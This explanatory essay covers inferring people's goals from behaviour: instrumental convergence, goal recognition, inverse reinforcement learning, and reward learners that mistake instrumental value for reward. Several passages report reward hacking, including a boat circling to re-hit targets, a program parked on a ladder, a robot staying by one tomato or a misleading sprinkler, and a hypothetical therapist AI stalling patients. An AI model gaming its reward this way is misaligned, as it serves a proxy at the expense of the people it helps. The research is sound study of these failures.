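The best-known result is from 2021, when Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available (Clark, 2026, *The Veto Variable*).

Suppose, for example, that an agent that plans perfectly must choose between two doors. Behind the first is one prize, and behind the second are three, of which it may take one. If its rewards for the four prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the prizes are interchangeable, and the agent has a 75% chance of choosing the second door. This follows from symmetry, because whenever the favourite is behind the first door, swapping its reward with that of each other prize in turn gives three cases in which the second door is better.

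The theorem is about optimal plans and covers most, but not all, reward functions. Gallow adds that Turner and colleagues assume "small world" decisions, where the description of an outcome omits some relevant information, such as which choice led to it. In such a model, an agent can care which prize it gets but may be unable to care which door it used.

Gallow allows agents to care about their choices too, and asks what a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires would do. For any two options in a one-off decision, it is equally likely to prefer either. If the decision has three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In a series of decisions, it also tends to favour choices that allow more choices later, as in the example with the doors, and in many cases it tends to preserve its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*,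 by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Keeping options open can even be dangerous. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent that commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option. The tendencies Gallow does find may be weak, since an option can be more likely to be chosen than the alternatives and still be unlikely.

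These criticisms matter most for predictions about agents whose desires could be anything. Human desires are far from a random sample, and many of the things people want cost money. An observer can also find out how often people with various goals save money, instead of deriving it from a theorem.

### Why saving is weak evidence about a goal

Suppose an observer thinks a woman is equally likely to want to buy a house, travel or support a relative. The first two rows of the table give the probability of each action under each goal, and the last two give the observer's beliefs after seeing one of the actions.

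| | Buy a house | Travel | Support a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that she saves money | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Probability that she books flights | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Belief after seeing only that she saves | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Belief after seeing only that she books flights | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

If she saves, the likelihood ratio for buying a house over travelling is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, so the observer's beliefs hardly change. If she books flights, the ratio is 16 to 1 in favour of travelling over either of the other goals.

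Saving is weak evidence here because its probability is nearly the same under all three goals. Even an action with a probability of only 0.1 under each goal would be just as uninformative. An action that helps with most goals can still be good evidence if people with some of those goals take it much more often than people with the others.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which goals the observer is comparing. If the woman might instead want to enjoy her money now, and people with that goal save only 10% of the time, her saving favours buying a house over spending now by nine to one. The observer then learns that she probably wants something later, but not what. How she saves may reveal more. An account that pays a bonus only to house buyers is much better evidence that she wants a house than an ordinary savings account.

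If saving is useful for all three goals, a helper can find her a better interest rate without knowing which goal she has. It needs to know her goal when it starts spending the money for her, or when saving more would mean giving up something else she wants.

### How goal-recognition software treats shared steps

Some goal-recognition software already gives less weight to steps that many goals share. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that achieves a goal.

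Their software receives a list of candidate goals and works out landmarks for each. It then weights each landmark by how few of the candidates share it:

uniqueness of a landmark = 1 / number of candidate goals that need it

The software scores each goal by dividing the total uniqueness of the goal's landmarks reached so far by the total uniqueness of all its landmarks. It returns the goal with the highest score, or several goals if their scores are close.

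In one example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. Block D must be on the table for all three words, so that landmark has a weight of 1/3. Block E must be on D for RED and BED, so that landmark has a weight of 1/2. R must be on E only for RED, so that landmark has a weight of 1. The observed actions are taking E off A and putting it on D. RED then scores 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42, and RED is the correct answer.

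The two moves are equally necessary for RED and BED, but RED scores higher because two landmarks involving block R, including that nothing is on top of it, were true before the agent did anything. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited*, found that leaving out landmarks that are already true in the initial state improves goal recognition. Similarly, money that someone inherited is weaker evidence of what she wants than money she chose to save.

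Pereira and colleagues tested the uniqueness score on thousands of problems from 15 planning domains, including deliveries and block stacking. They compared it with a simpler score based on the proportion of landmarks reached for each part of a goal. The simpler score was often more accurate, but the uniqueness score returned fewer candidates. The table covers the block-stacking problems, which had about 20 candidate goals each. It shows how often the correct goal was among those returned when the software returned only the highest-scoring goals.

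| Share of actions observed | Simpler score | Uniqueness score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.9% | 31.6% |
| 30% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| 50% | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| 70% | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both scores took less than a second to calculate, while two earlier methods took up to about 25 seconds and 20 minutes respectively. The main benefit of landmarks was therefore speed, and weighting them by uniqueness did not generally make the software more accurate.

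One possible reason is that uniqueness is only a rough substitute for a likelihood ratio. A step that is equally probable under every goal should leave their relative odds unchanged. In the blocks example, though, a landmark shared by all three words adds about 0.05 to RED's score and 0.04 to SAD's, because SAD's landmarks have a greater total weight. The score also doesn't account for how often people take steps that are useful but not strictly necessary, as saving usually is.

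### When a learner concludes that money is the goal

Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when one candidate goal is a subgoal of another. Suppose an agent has to pass through position d to reach position g, and both are candidate goals. Any score based on the distance to a goal will rank d above g until the agent has passed d and is closer to g than to d. Similarly, if the candidates include both "have savings" and "own a house", a learner using such a score will infer that a saver's goal is to have savings, and will not revise this until she starts to spend them.

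A Bayesian learner can make a similar mistake. Suppose it assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the woman wants money for itself, and divides the remaining 0.9 equally among thirty things she might use it for. She has a 95% chance of saving in any month if she wants money for itself, and a 90% chance if she has one of the other goals. After seeing her save once, the learner assigns about 0.105 to the hypothesis that she wants money for itself, and about 0.03 to each of the other goals.

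The learner should still assign a probability of almost 90% to her wanting the money for something else. But wanting money for itself is now more than three times as probable as any other single hypothesis. A learner that acts only on its most probable hypothesis would help her hoard. To avoid this, it has to add up the probabilities of all the goals for which money is a means.

Small differences can also add up. If the learner treats every month as independent evidence and the woman never misses a payment, the probability that she wants money for its own sake rises to 0.44 after three years and 0.74 after five. But she may have set up a standing order in the first month. The later payments would then result from one decision, and the learner would be making the same mistake as when it treats each evening of a habit as independent.

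Changing goals cause another problem. Suppose she saves for a house, buys it, and then starts saving for a long trip. A learner that assumes she has one fixed goal can't explain both periods of saving by a wish for a house, but it can explain them by a wish for money. Saving in many circumstances therefore seems to support the wrong hypothesis, that money is her final goal. The learner needs to consider that she may have wanted different things at different times, and that money was useful for all of them.

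How she uses the money is better evidence. Someone who wants money for itself should be reluctant to spend it unless spending it protects her or brings in more. Suppose a suitable house comes up for sale, and she has a 90% chance of paying the deposit if she has been saving for a house, but only a 5% chance if she wants money for itself. Paying the deposit then favours the first explanation by 18 to 1. It would be weaker evidence if she expected to sell the house at a profit. Even if she wants to live there, the house may be a means to something else, such as being near her mother.

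The learner can also watch whether she keeps saving once she has enough for the deposit. If she stops, she was probably saving for the house. If she continues, she may want money for itself, but she may also have a new goal, a habit or a fear of losing her job. Researchers can test this more directly by making a resource useless.

### When people pursue the medium

People sometimes pursue money or points at the expense of what they could get with them. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) defines a medium as a token with no value in itself that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. In the paper's experiments, adding a medium could change which option people chose.

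AcaWiki's research summary *Medium maximization* describes students choosing between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. Suppose the shorter job earned 60 points and the longer one 100, and the points could be exchanged only for these ice creams. A student who prefers vanilla might choose the longer job because it earns more points, even though she would work longer for an ice cream she likes less.

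Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage and identify two other illusions. A medium can make an uncertain outcome look certain, for instance if the points are guaranteed but what they will buy is not. It can also hide diminishing returns, when each extra unit of effort earns the same number of points but each additional point adds less to the reward.

An observer can learn more from a choice like this than from ordinary saving, because getting more of the medium leads to a worse outcome. Suppose the student values vanilla at 10 and pistachio at 9, and each minute of work subtracts 1. The shorter job is then worth 4 to her and the longer one 2. If she cares only about ice cream and effort, she has a 12% chance of choosing the longer job with β at 1. If each point is also worth 0.05 to her, the two jobs are equally attractive and the chance is 50%. She is therefore about four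 times as likely to choose the longer job if she values the points themselves. An observer who didn't know that she prefers vanilla could instead conclude that she likes pistachio.

But even a strong preference for more points doesn't show that she wants them for themselves. She may only be using the number of points as a shortcut for judging which job is better. Spiller and Ariely (2020) describe how a medium draws people's attention away from what they will eventually consume. They also note that people respond to changes in the face value of prices and wages even when the real value stays the same. In that case, a learner that treats points as the student's final goal would mistake a planning error for a desire, and might get her more points instead of the ice cream she prefers. It could check by pointing out what the points will buy. If she changes her mind, she was probably using them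 as a shortcut.

A miser is someone who seems to want money even after thinking about what it is for. In one of Aesop's fables, a miser buries a lump of gold and visits it every day until someone steals it. A neighbour tells him to bury a stone in its place, since he never used the gold anyway. But a man saving gold for emergencies would also leave it buried while nothing went wrong, and a stone would be no use to him in a famine. An observer therefore can't tell from years of untouched gold whether its owner is a miser or is saving for an emergency. If he still leaves it buried during a famine, he is probably a miser.

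*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells the legend of King Midas, who saw gold as the most concrete measure of wealth and wished for everything he touched to turn into it. He had overlooked his desires to eat and to hug the people he loved, and he discovered that gold mattered less to him than he had thought. Someone who had watched him collect gold for years might have made the same wish for him, because gold had never before interfered with the other things he wanted.

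## Learners that mistake value for reward

People choose a step by its value, which includes any reward from the step itself and the later reward it leads to. A learner that sees only their choices has to work out how much of that value was reward from the step itself. If someone is saving for a house and the learner counts the whole value of the savings as reward, it will keep saving on their behalf instead of buying the house.

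### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the woman in the bakery example plans perfectly and always walks from her office to the bakery and on to her mother's flat. A reward for bringing bread to the flat would explain her route, but so would an equal reward for each step she takes and none for any other step. A reward function that gives every action the same reward also fits, because every route is then equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use reward functions like the last two to show how little we can learn about a perfect planner's rewards from its behaviour.

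In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a whole family of reward functions that recommend the same behaviour. Programmers often add rewards for partial progress so that a program learns faster, a practice known as reward shaping. The result identifies additions that leave the best plan unchanged. One can assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and change the rewards like this:

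R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. The discount factor γ (not the γ of the maze models) is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

Take a chain of three states: a start, a waypoint and a goal, where the run ends. The only original reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 1 at the waypoint and 0 elsewhere.

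| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to waypoint | 0 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Waypoint to goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Waypoint back to start | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Staying at the waypoint | 0 | 0 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |

The best plan is still to go to the goal, even though the shaped rewards suggest that the agent wants only the waypoint. From the start, that plan earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with the original rewards and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 with the shaped ones. Under the shaped rewards, an agent that stops at the waypoint receives −0.1 at every step, which adds up to −1 after discounting. Going on to the goal earns 0, so it is better than staying by 1, as it was with the original rewards.

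This works for any potential because the added rewards cancel. Whatever the agent gains by entering a state, it loses when it leaves one step later, once discounting is taken into account. Only the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same for every plan.

Even if a helper finds a way to skip the waypoint, the shaped rewards still rank the routes correctly. With either set of rewards, going directly from the start to the goal earns 1, while going through the waypoint earns 0.9. So a learner that infers the shaped rewards is wrong about what the agent wants, but will still help it correctly.

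The learner goes wrong if it adds 0.9 for every arrival at the waypoint but subtracts nothing for leaving. Going to the goal then earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, while walking back and forth between the start and the waypoint earns about 4.7. Marklund and colleagues recall two programs that found loops of this kind. One steered a bicycle and received rewards for getting closer to its destination, so it circled the destination without arriving. The other raced a boat and received rewards for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles and kept hitting the same targets.

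### What imperfect planners reveal

An agent that follows the softmax rule reveals more than a perfect planner does, because the frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the others. Cao and colleagues prove that this still isn't enough. Suppose an observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state, how the environment works and how the agent discounts the future. The observer can then choose any value function v at all, and exactly one reward function will both produce the observed behaviour and have v as its value function:

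R(s, a) = λ log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The parameter λ is 1/β, so it is higher for agents that choose more randomly.

Suppose the woman turns left towards the bakery on 73% of evenings and goes straight on otherwise. If λ is 1 and γ is 0.9, turning left must be worth one unit more overall than going straight on, but the observer can divide that unit between immediate and future reward in any way.

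| How much more value the bakery street has than the direct street | Reward for turning left, compared with going straight on | What the observer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | She likes the turn for itself |
| 1.11 | 0 | She turns only for what comes later |
| 2 | −0.8 | She dislikes the turn but puts up with it |

All three rows predict that she will turn left 73% of the time, however long the observer watches.

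If there are 10 states with 4 actions in each, the observer has to infer 40 rewards. The agent's behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1. The missing 10 are the values of the states. The observer can infer these, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, by watching the same agent under sufficiently different conditions.

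### Asking people to compare clips

A learner can also show people examples of behaviour and ask which they prefer. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers have used to train language models and programs that play games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used it to train programs on nine video games without giving them the score, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). An annotator compared pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long. A neural network learned rewards that explained the annotator's answers, and the program learned to play for those rewards.

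The method depends on an assumption about how people compare clips:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards within the two clips, known as their partial returns. In this formula, the choice doesn't depend on anything that might happen after a clip ends.

For most tasks, it is implausible that people judge a short stretch of behavior only by the rewards within it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who compares short passages from chess games and cares only about winning. This person will often prefer a passage in which a player captures the opponent's queen, because the capture makes a win more likely. A learner that looks only for rewards within the passage will conclude that the person likes capturing queens for its own sake.

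*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes two clips of an agent that loses one point for each step until it finishes its task. The agent loses two points in each two-step clip. In one, it makes the best possible progress, and in the other it ends up four points worse off than it could have. The formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. They presumably prefer the one with better progress, and the learner can fit this preference only by assigning extra reward to the places along the way.

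### When a little value in the reward ruins the plan

Marklund and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2026, ask how much harm this mistake can do. They say that a learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

c r̂(s) + k = (1 − d) r(s) + d V*(s)

Here r is the true reward and V* is the value of a state under the best plan, measured relative to the long-run average. The degree of conflation d (β in the paper) is above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k allow for differences in scale and starting point, which don't change the best plan.

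Their example has three states, which can be pictured as an ordinary day, a day spent queueing for concert tickets, and the day of the concert. An ordinary day has a reward of 0, queueing has −1, and the concert has a large reward, M. Tickets go on sale with probability ε each day, so a person who wants to go may have many ordinary days before she can join the queue. Once there, she can go on to the concert or stay in the queue for another day. After the concert, she returns to ordinary days.

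Let M be 20 and let tickets go on sale one day in 30. On average, each cycle has 30 ordinary days, one day of queueing and one concert. The true average reward is (20 − 1) / 32, or about 0.59 a day. Suppose the learner gets the other two rewards right but gives queueing a reward of 1 instead of −1.

| Average reward per day | Tickets on sale 1 day in 30 | Tickets on sale 1 day in 15 |
|---|---|---|
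| Going to concerts, by the learned rewards | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Staying in the queue, by the learned rewards | 1 | 1 |
| Going to concerts, by the true rewards | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| Staying in the queue, by the true rewards | −1 | −1 |

If tickets go on sale one day in 30, a helper that maximises the learned rewards will keep her in the queue forever, the worst possible outcome for her. The same mistake does no harm if tickets go on sale one day in 15, and the switch between these outcomes comes at one day in 19.

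The learned reward for queueing is only a twentieth of the concert's, so the mistake looks small. However, the queue's true value is high. When tickets are on sale one day in 30, being in the queue is worth 17.8 more than an ordinary day, and being at the concert is worth 19.4 more. A mixture of about 11% value and 89% reward is therefore enough to produce the learned reward for queueing. In this environment, the helper starts to go wrong when the degree of conflation passes about 9%. If tickets go on sale twice as often, the threshold is about 13%.

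Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues generalises this result for the three-state example. However small the degree of conflation d, a helper that maximises the learned rewards will stay at the instrumental state if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof guarantees this when ε is below d/3 and M is above 9/d². With 10% conflation, the guarantee requires M above 900, but the failure can happen at a much smaller M, as in the example where M is 20.

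The theorem shows that for any given degree of conflation, however slight, there is an environment in which it does harm. In any one version of the example, though, a small enough degree is harmless. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make harm likely: people can't reach the most rewarding states often, and they can easily remain in or return to states that have high value but low reward. For instance, the woman's mother has supper only once a day, but a helper could take the woman to the bakery many times a day.

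They also describe an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients often begin by resisting a compulsion, such as hand-washing, for a minute or so, then build up to longer periods. If the system learns to treat each short success as rewarding in itself, it may repeat the first exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming. A developer could correct this behaviour when it appeared, but the system might then get stuck at another stage.

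### How the learner comes to count value as reward

Theorem 2 shows how ordinary learning from comparisons can produce the most extreme conflation of value with reward. It assumes that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus the value of its final state.

Suppose someone compares two one-step clips that start in the same state and end in states x and y. The reward in the starting state is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the person's choice depends on V(x) − V(y). A learner that assumes people add up only the rewards in each clip explains the choice by r̂(x) − r̂(y). With unlimited data, it will match the person's choices exactly, which requires:

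r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y)

If such comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. The learner has then mistaken value for reward, even though it predicts every one of these choices perfectly.

In the three-state example, Theorem 3 shows that if the person knows the true values and the learner makes this mistake, the learner will keep her in the queue for any ε between 0 and 1, provided M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). If tickets are on sale one day in 15, M only has to exceed about 1.08. When M is 20, the learned rewards for the queue and the concert are 16.8 and 18.9 above that of an ordinary day. Staying in the queue earns 16.8 a day, compared with about 2.1 for going to concerts, so more frequent ticket sales no longer protect her.

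Longer clips contain more actual reward, and from them the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture. They expect the same kind of failure in more complicated environments but have not proved it.

### A ladder and a tomato

The best-known example comes from experiments by Ibarz and colleagues with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character has to use a ladder to get a key. As Marklund and colleagues describe it, the trained program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned rewards were high at a place that players usually reach just before success. Getting the key could earn the true reward only once, but the program could stay on the ladder indefinitely.

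The theory predicts this, though the annotators' expectations may not be the whole explanation. Ibarz and colleagues told their human annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, and in most of their experiments a program supplied the preferences according to the game's true score. Such a program never rewards anything for what it might lead to later. But a clip that ends with the key also includes the last steps on the ladder, and the learner receives only a preference for the whole clip, so it may have given the ladder some of the credit for the key.

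In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) show that a learner can make a similar mistake even when people's expectations play no part. In their small grid, a robot waters tomatoes and earns true reward only the first time it visits each plant. The learner compared complete 100-step runs, and simulated annotators preferred those with more true reward, apart from some random error.

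The learner's 1,800 comparisons included many pairs in which the run with more visits to tomatoes was better. From these it learned that being at a tomato was rewarding, and it trained the robot to stay beside a single plant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this a confusion of instrumental and terminal goals. This use of the terms is looser than in the theorems, because the first visit to each plant does have reward of its own. The learner wrongly extended that reward to every later moment at the plant.

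### Learning reward and expectations together

Marklund and Van Roy propose that a learner should assume people choose by bootstrapped return and estimate the two parts separately:

score of a clip = total reward within the clip + V(final state)

V represents what the person expects to happen after the clip, and that expectation can be wrong. The learner fits both V and the reward function to the person's choices, then discards V and uses only the reward function to decide what to do.

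Comparing clips can separate the two parts because clips show outcomes that the person didn't have to bring about. Suppose the woman compares two ways of spending the same half hour. In one, she buys a loaf at the bakery and takes it to her mother. In the other, a courier delivers the loaf and she walks straight to the flat. Both end with her at the flat and bread on the table, so V is the same and cancels out. If she prefers the first, she gets something from the trip itself. The comparison no longer isolates the trip if V differs between the endings, for example because going to the bakery keeps up a friendship with the baker that she will need later.

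Marklund and Van Roy prove that, if two assumptions hold, any pair of functions that fits all of a person's preferences between clips gives the right preferences between complete futures. The first is that some reward function can express what the person wants in the long run. The second is that they prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The proof also requires the person to imagine that a clip affects later events only temporarily, so it would not cover a decision they think will permanently change their life.

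In a test on a 25-square grid, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so she valued the other corners highly. The learner recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its average error to a tenth of the range of rewards, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning was even slower when the simulated person gave more weight to the future, and faster when each pair of clips ended in the same square.

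The test used simulated people who chose exactly as the model assumed. The results therefore show that the method can work if people choose by bootstrapped return, but they don't show that real people choose this way.

### Learning which steps are good

Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge clips by how close each step comes to the best one available. The optimal advantage of an action measures this:

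A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Q* is the value of taking an action and then following the best plan. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Knox and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model of preferences based on advantage fits real people's preferences better than one based on partial return.

If people choose this way and the learner wrongly assumes that they add up rewards, it learns the advantage instead of the reward. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake is harmless as long as the learner gets the advantage exactly right. With the advantage used as the reward, no plan can earn more than 0 and only the best steps earn 0, so the best plans stay the same. In the three-state example, staying in the queue would earn about −1.6 a day and going on to the concert would earn 0, so the helper would not get stuck in the queue.

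Shaping the true reward with V* as the potential also gives the advantage. In the chain, V* is 0.9 at the start and 1 at the waypoint, so both steps towards the goal have a shaped reward of 0, while staying at the waypoint has a reward of −0.1. The learner still subtracts the potential of the state it leaves, and this subtraction keeps shaping from changing which policies are optimal.

This helps explain why one kind of mistaken learner gets stuck and the other doesn't. If two clips start in the same state and each action has only one possible result, the starting value is the same for both, so people choose identically whether they judge by bootstrapped return or by advantage. But the learner in Theorem 2 can attach rewards only to states, so it can't penalize the woman for remaining in the queue while still rewarding her for reaching it. A learner that attaches rewards to steps can do both,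 although it also needs to learn how large the penalty should be. The reward model used by Ibarz and colleagues took only the screen as input, not the program's actions.

In practice, the learned advantage will contain errors. Suppose the learner's estimates at the waypoint are all 0.15 too high, so its estimate is 0.15 for going to the goal and 0.05 for staying. If it treats these numbers as rewards, staying forever earns 0.5 and going to the goal earns only 0.15, so it stays. If it takes the step with the highest estimate, it goes to the goal. Knox and colleagues recommend the second method, which is also simpler because the learner doesn't need to plan. They argue that the usual way of fine-tuning language models already resembles this method, since the model learns to give the reply with the best score without adding up the scores of later replies.

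The weakness of this approach is that an advantage describes good steps only under particular circumstances. It identifies turning left as the best step, but doesn't separate the woman's wish for bread from her belief about where to get it. If she doesn't know the bakery has closed, the learner will copy her mistake. Marklund and Van Roy compare what happens with unlimited data when the person and the learner use different models. "Yes" means the learned rewards lead to the behaviour the person wants.

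| How the person judges clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does best, partly because it includes partial return as the special case in which V is 0 everywhere. But if people judge by advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three learners reliably infers what those people want.

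### Repairing a reward function

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a reward function that a person wrote and correct it where it leads to bad behaviour. In each round, their method trains a program on the current rewards, collects comparisons between that program's runs and those of a reference program, and learns a correction to add to the original rewards. The method is designed to leave the original rewards unchanged where they already ranked a pair of runs correctly. Where they ranked a pair wrongly, it is designed to favour lowering the rewards in the worse run over raising them in the better one. This suits reward functions in which the rewards for some steps are too high, as rewards for means often are.

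The researchers tested the method on the tomato grid and on simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. By the end of training, it matched or outperformed every alternative tested in all four environments, usually with fewer comparisons. It also avoided getting stuck beside one tomato. But the written reward functions mostly had other faults, such as leaving out the political consequences of lockdowns or rewarding the robot for standing at a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the method fixes exploitable rewards in general than that it distinguishes means from ends.

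The method needs a hand-written reward function that is roughly suitable and a reference program to compare with, although even a randomly initialised reference program worked in the tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained program stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference program. They assume that people compare runs without error and judge them by how far they fall short of the best plan, but the simulated preferences in the experiments were noisy and based on total reward.

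Repair can also stop before the rewards are right. In the concert ticket example, the learner gave queueing a reward of 1 when it should have been −1. With tickets on sale one day in 30, lowering that reward to 0.6 is enough for the helper to take her to concerts again, because going to concerts then earns 0.64 a day. The helper now behaves perfectly, and further comparisons with a worse reference program may do little to correct the learned rewards. If tickets later go on sale only one day in 40, going to concerts earns 0.49 a day by those rewards, and the helper puts her back in the queue.

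## Changing the environment to tell ends from means

In the concert ticket example, the helper behaved perfectly until tickets became harder to get, when its mistake about queueing began to do harm. A learner can look for such changes, or make them, before it relies on what it has learned. People drop a means when it stops leading to its end, or when they get the end some other way, but they keep pursuing the end.

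Some of the experiments described so far separate ends from means by changing the situation. Feeding a rat until it no longer wants pellets removes the end, and laying a toy beside a cloth instead of on it breaks the link between means and end. In the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues moved the alien's starting place, which could test whether it meant to reach a certain spot, but not why. To find out why, an observer has to change what happens when the alien reaches the spot.

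### Three changes to the walk home

Suppose an observer of the woman in the bakery example sees three changes at different times. First, a courier brings bread to her mother. After the courier stops coming, roadworks close the woman's usual street, so she needs a new route to the bakery. Later still, the relatives who share the custom of bringing home a loaf are away. The table gives made-up probabilities that she goes to the bakery after each change, under four readings of her stop.

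| Why she stops | A courier brings her mother bread | Roadworks close her usual street | Nobody who shares the custom is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to her mother's bread | Goes straight home (0.05) | Finds another way (0.90) | Goes as usual (0.95) |
| End in itself | Goes as usual (0.95) | Finds another way (0.90) | Goes as usual (0.95) |
| Habit | Goes as usual, at least for a while (0.90) | Probably goes home, because the usual cue is missing (0.20) | Goes as usual (0.95) |
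| Custom | Goes as usual (0.90) | Finds another way, or buys a loaf elsewhere (0.70) | May not bother (0.30) |

If the observer starts with equal probabilities for the four readings and she goes to the bakery every time, the observer's beliefs change like this:

| She has gone to the bakery despite | Means | End | Habit | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The courier | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| The courier and the roadworks | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
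| All three changes | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

If she still goes to the bakery when the courier comes, this almost rules out the explanation that the bakery is a means but leaves the other three about equally probable. An observer would have no good reason to conclude that she loves the bakery rather than that she goes there out of habit. The result is more informative if she goes straight home, because the probability that the bakery was a means then rises from 0.25 to 0.79.

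The roadworks help to identify a habit only if the habit is taking a particular route. They can't reveal a habitual goal of going to the bakery, but reminding her at the corner that her mother already has bread might.

The courier also has to supply everything the woman went for. If her mother cares less about the bread than about her daughter bringing it, the woman will keep going after the deliveries start, and the observer will wrongly conclude that the stop is an end. The observer's mistake is describing her end as "my mother has bread" when it is really "my mother has bread from me".

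### What two environments reveal

The mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning leads to the same idea. As long as nothing changes, watching the woman turn left towards the bakery on 73% of evenings can't show how much she likes the turn itself.

Now suppose the bakery moves away and both streets lead to the same junction. Her choice no longer affects what happens next, so any remaining preference must be for the turn itself.

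| Reward for turning left, compared with going straight on | Turns left before the change | Turns left after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (she likes the turn) | 73% | 73% |
| 0 (she turns only for what comes later) | 73% | 50% |
| −0.8 (she dislikes the turn) | 73% | 31% |

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an observer knows how two agents with the same reward function behave, and the agents differ in how they discount the future or in what their actions lead to. If the difference is sufficient, at most one reward function fits both agents, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. The two agents can be the same person before and after such a change.

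The proof uses the formula that gives the reward for a step in terms of the agent's behaviour and an arbitrary value function v. Since the reward is the same in both environments, the two versions of the formula must agree for every state s and action a:

λ log P₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log P₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations. The only unknowns are the values of the 10 states in each environment, 20 in all. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. The observer can identify the reward, up to a constant, if and only if the number of independent equations is twice the number of states minus one, which is 19 here.

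### What counts as sufficiently different

Two environments are sufficiently different if an observer can't move reward between the present and the future in a way that fits the behaviour in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning (2022)* explains this condition in terms of shaping, which means adding rewards that leave the best plan unchanged. If shaping the original reward function with one potential in the first environment and another in the second would produce the same new function, the observer can't tell the new function from the original.

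Closing one street may not be enough to identify the whole reward function, because it changes the outcome of only one action at one corner. When the discount factor stays the same, each changed outcome can rule out only one way of shifting reward between present and future. With 10 states, at least nine of the 40 outcomes must therefore change before the observer can identify the whole function. The observer can still learn something narrower from one closed street, such as whether the woman likes a particular turn.

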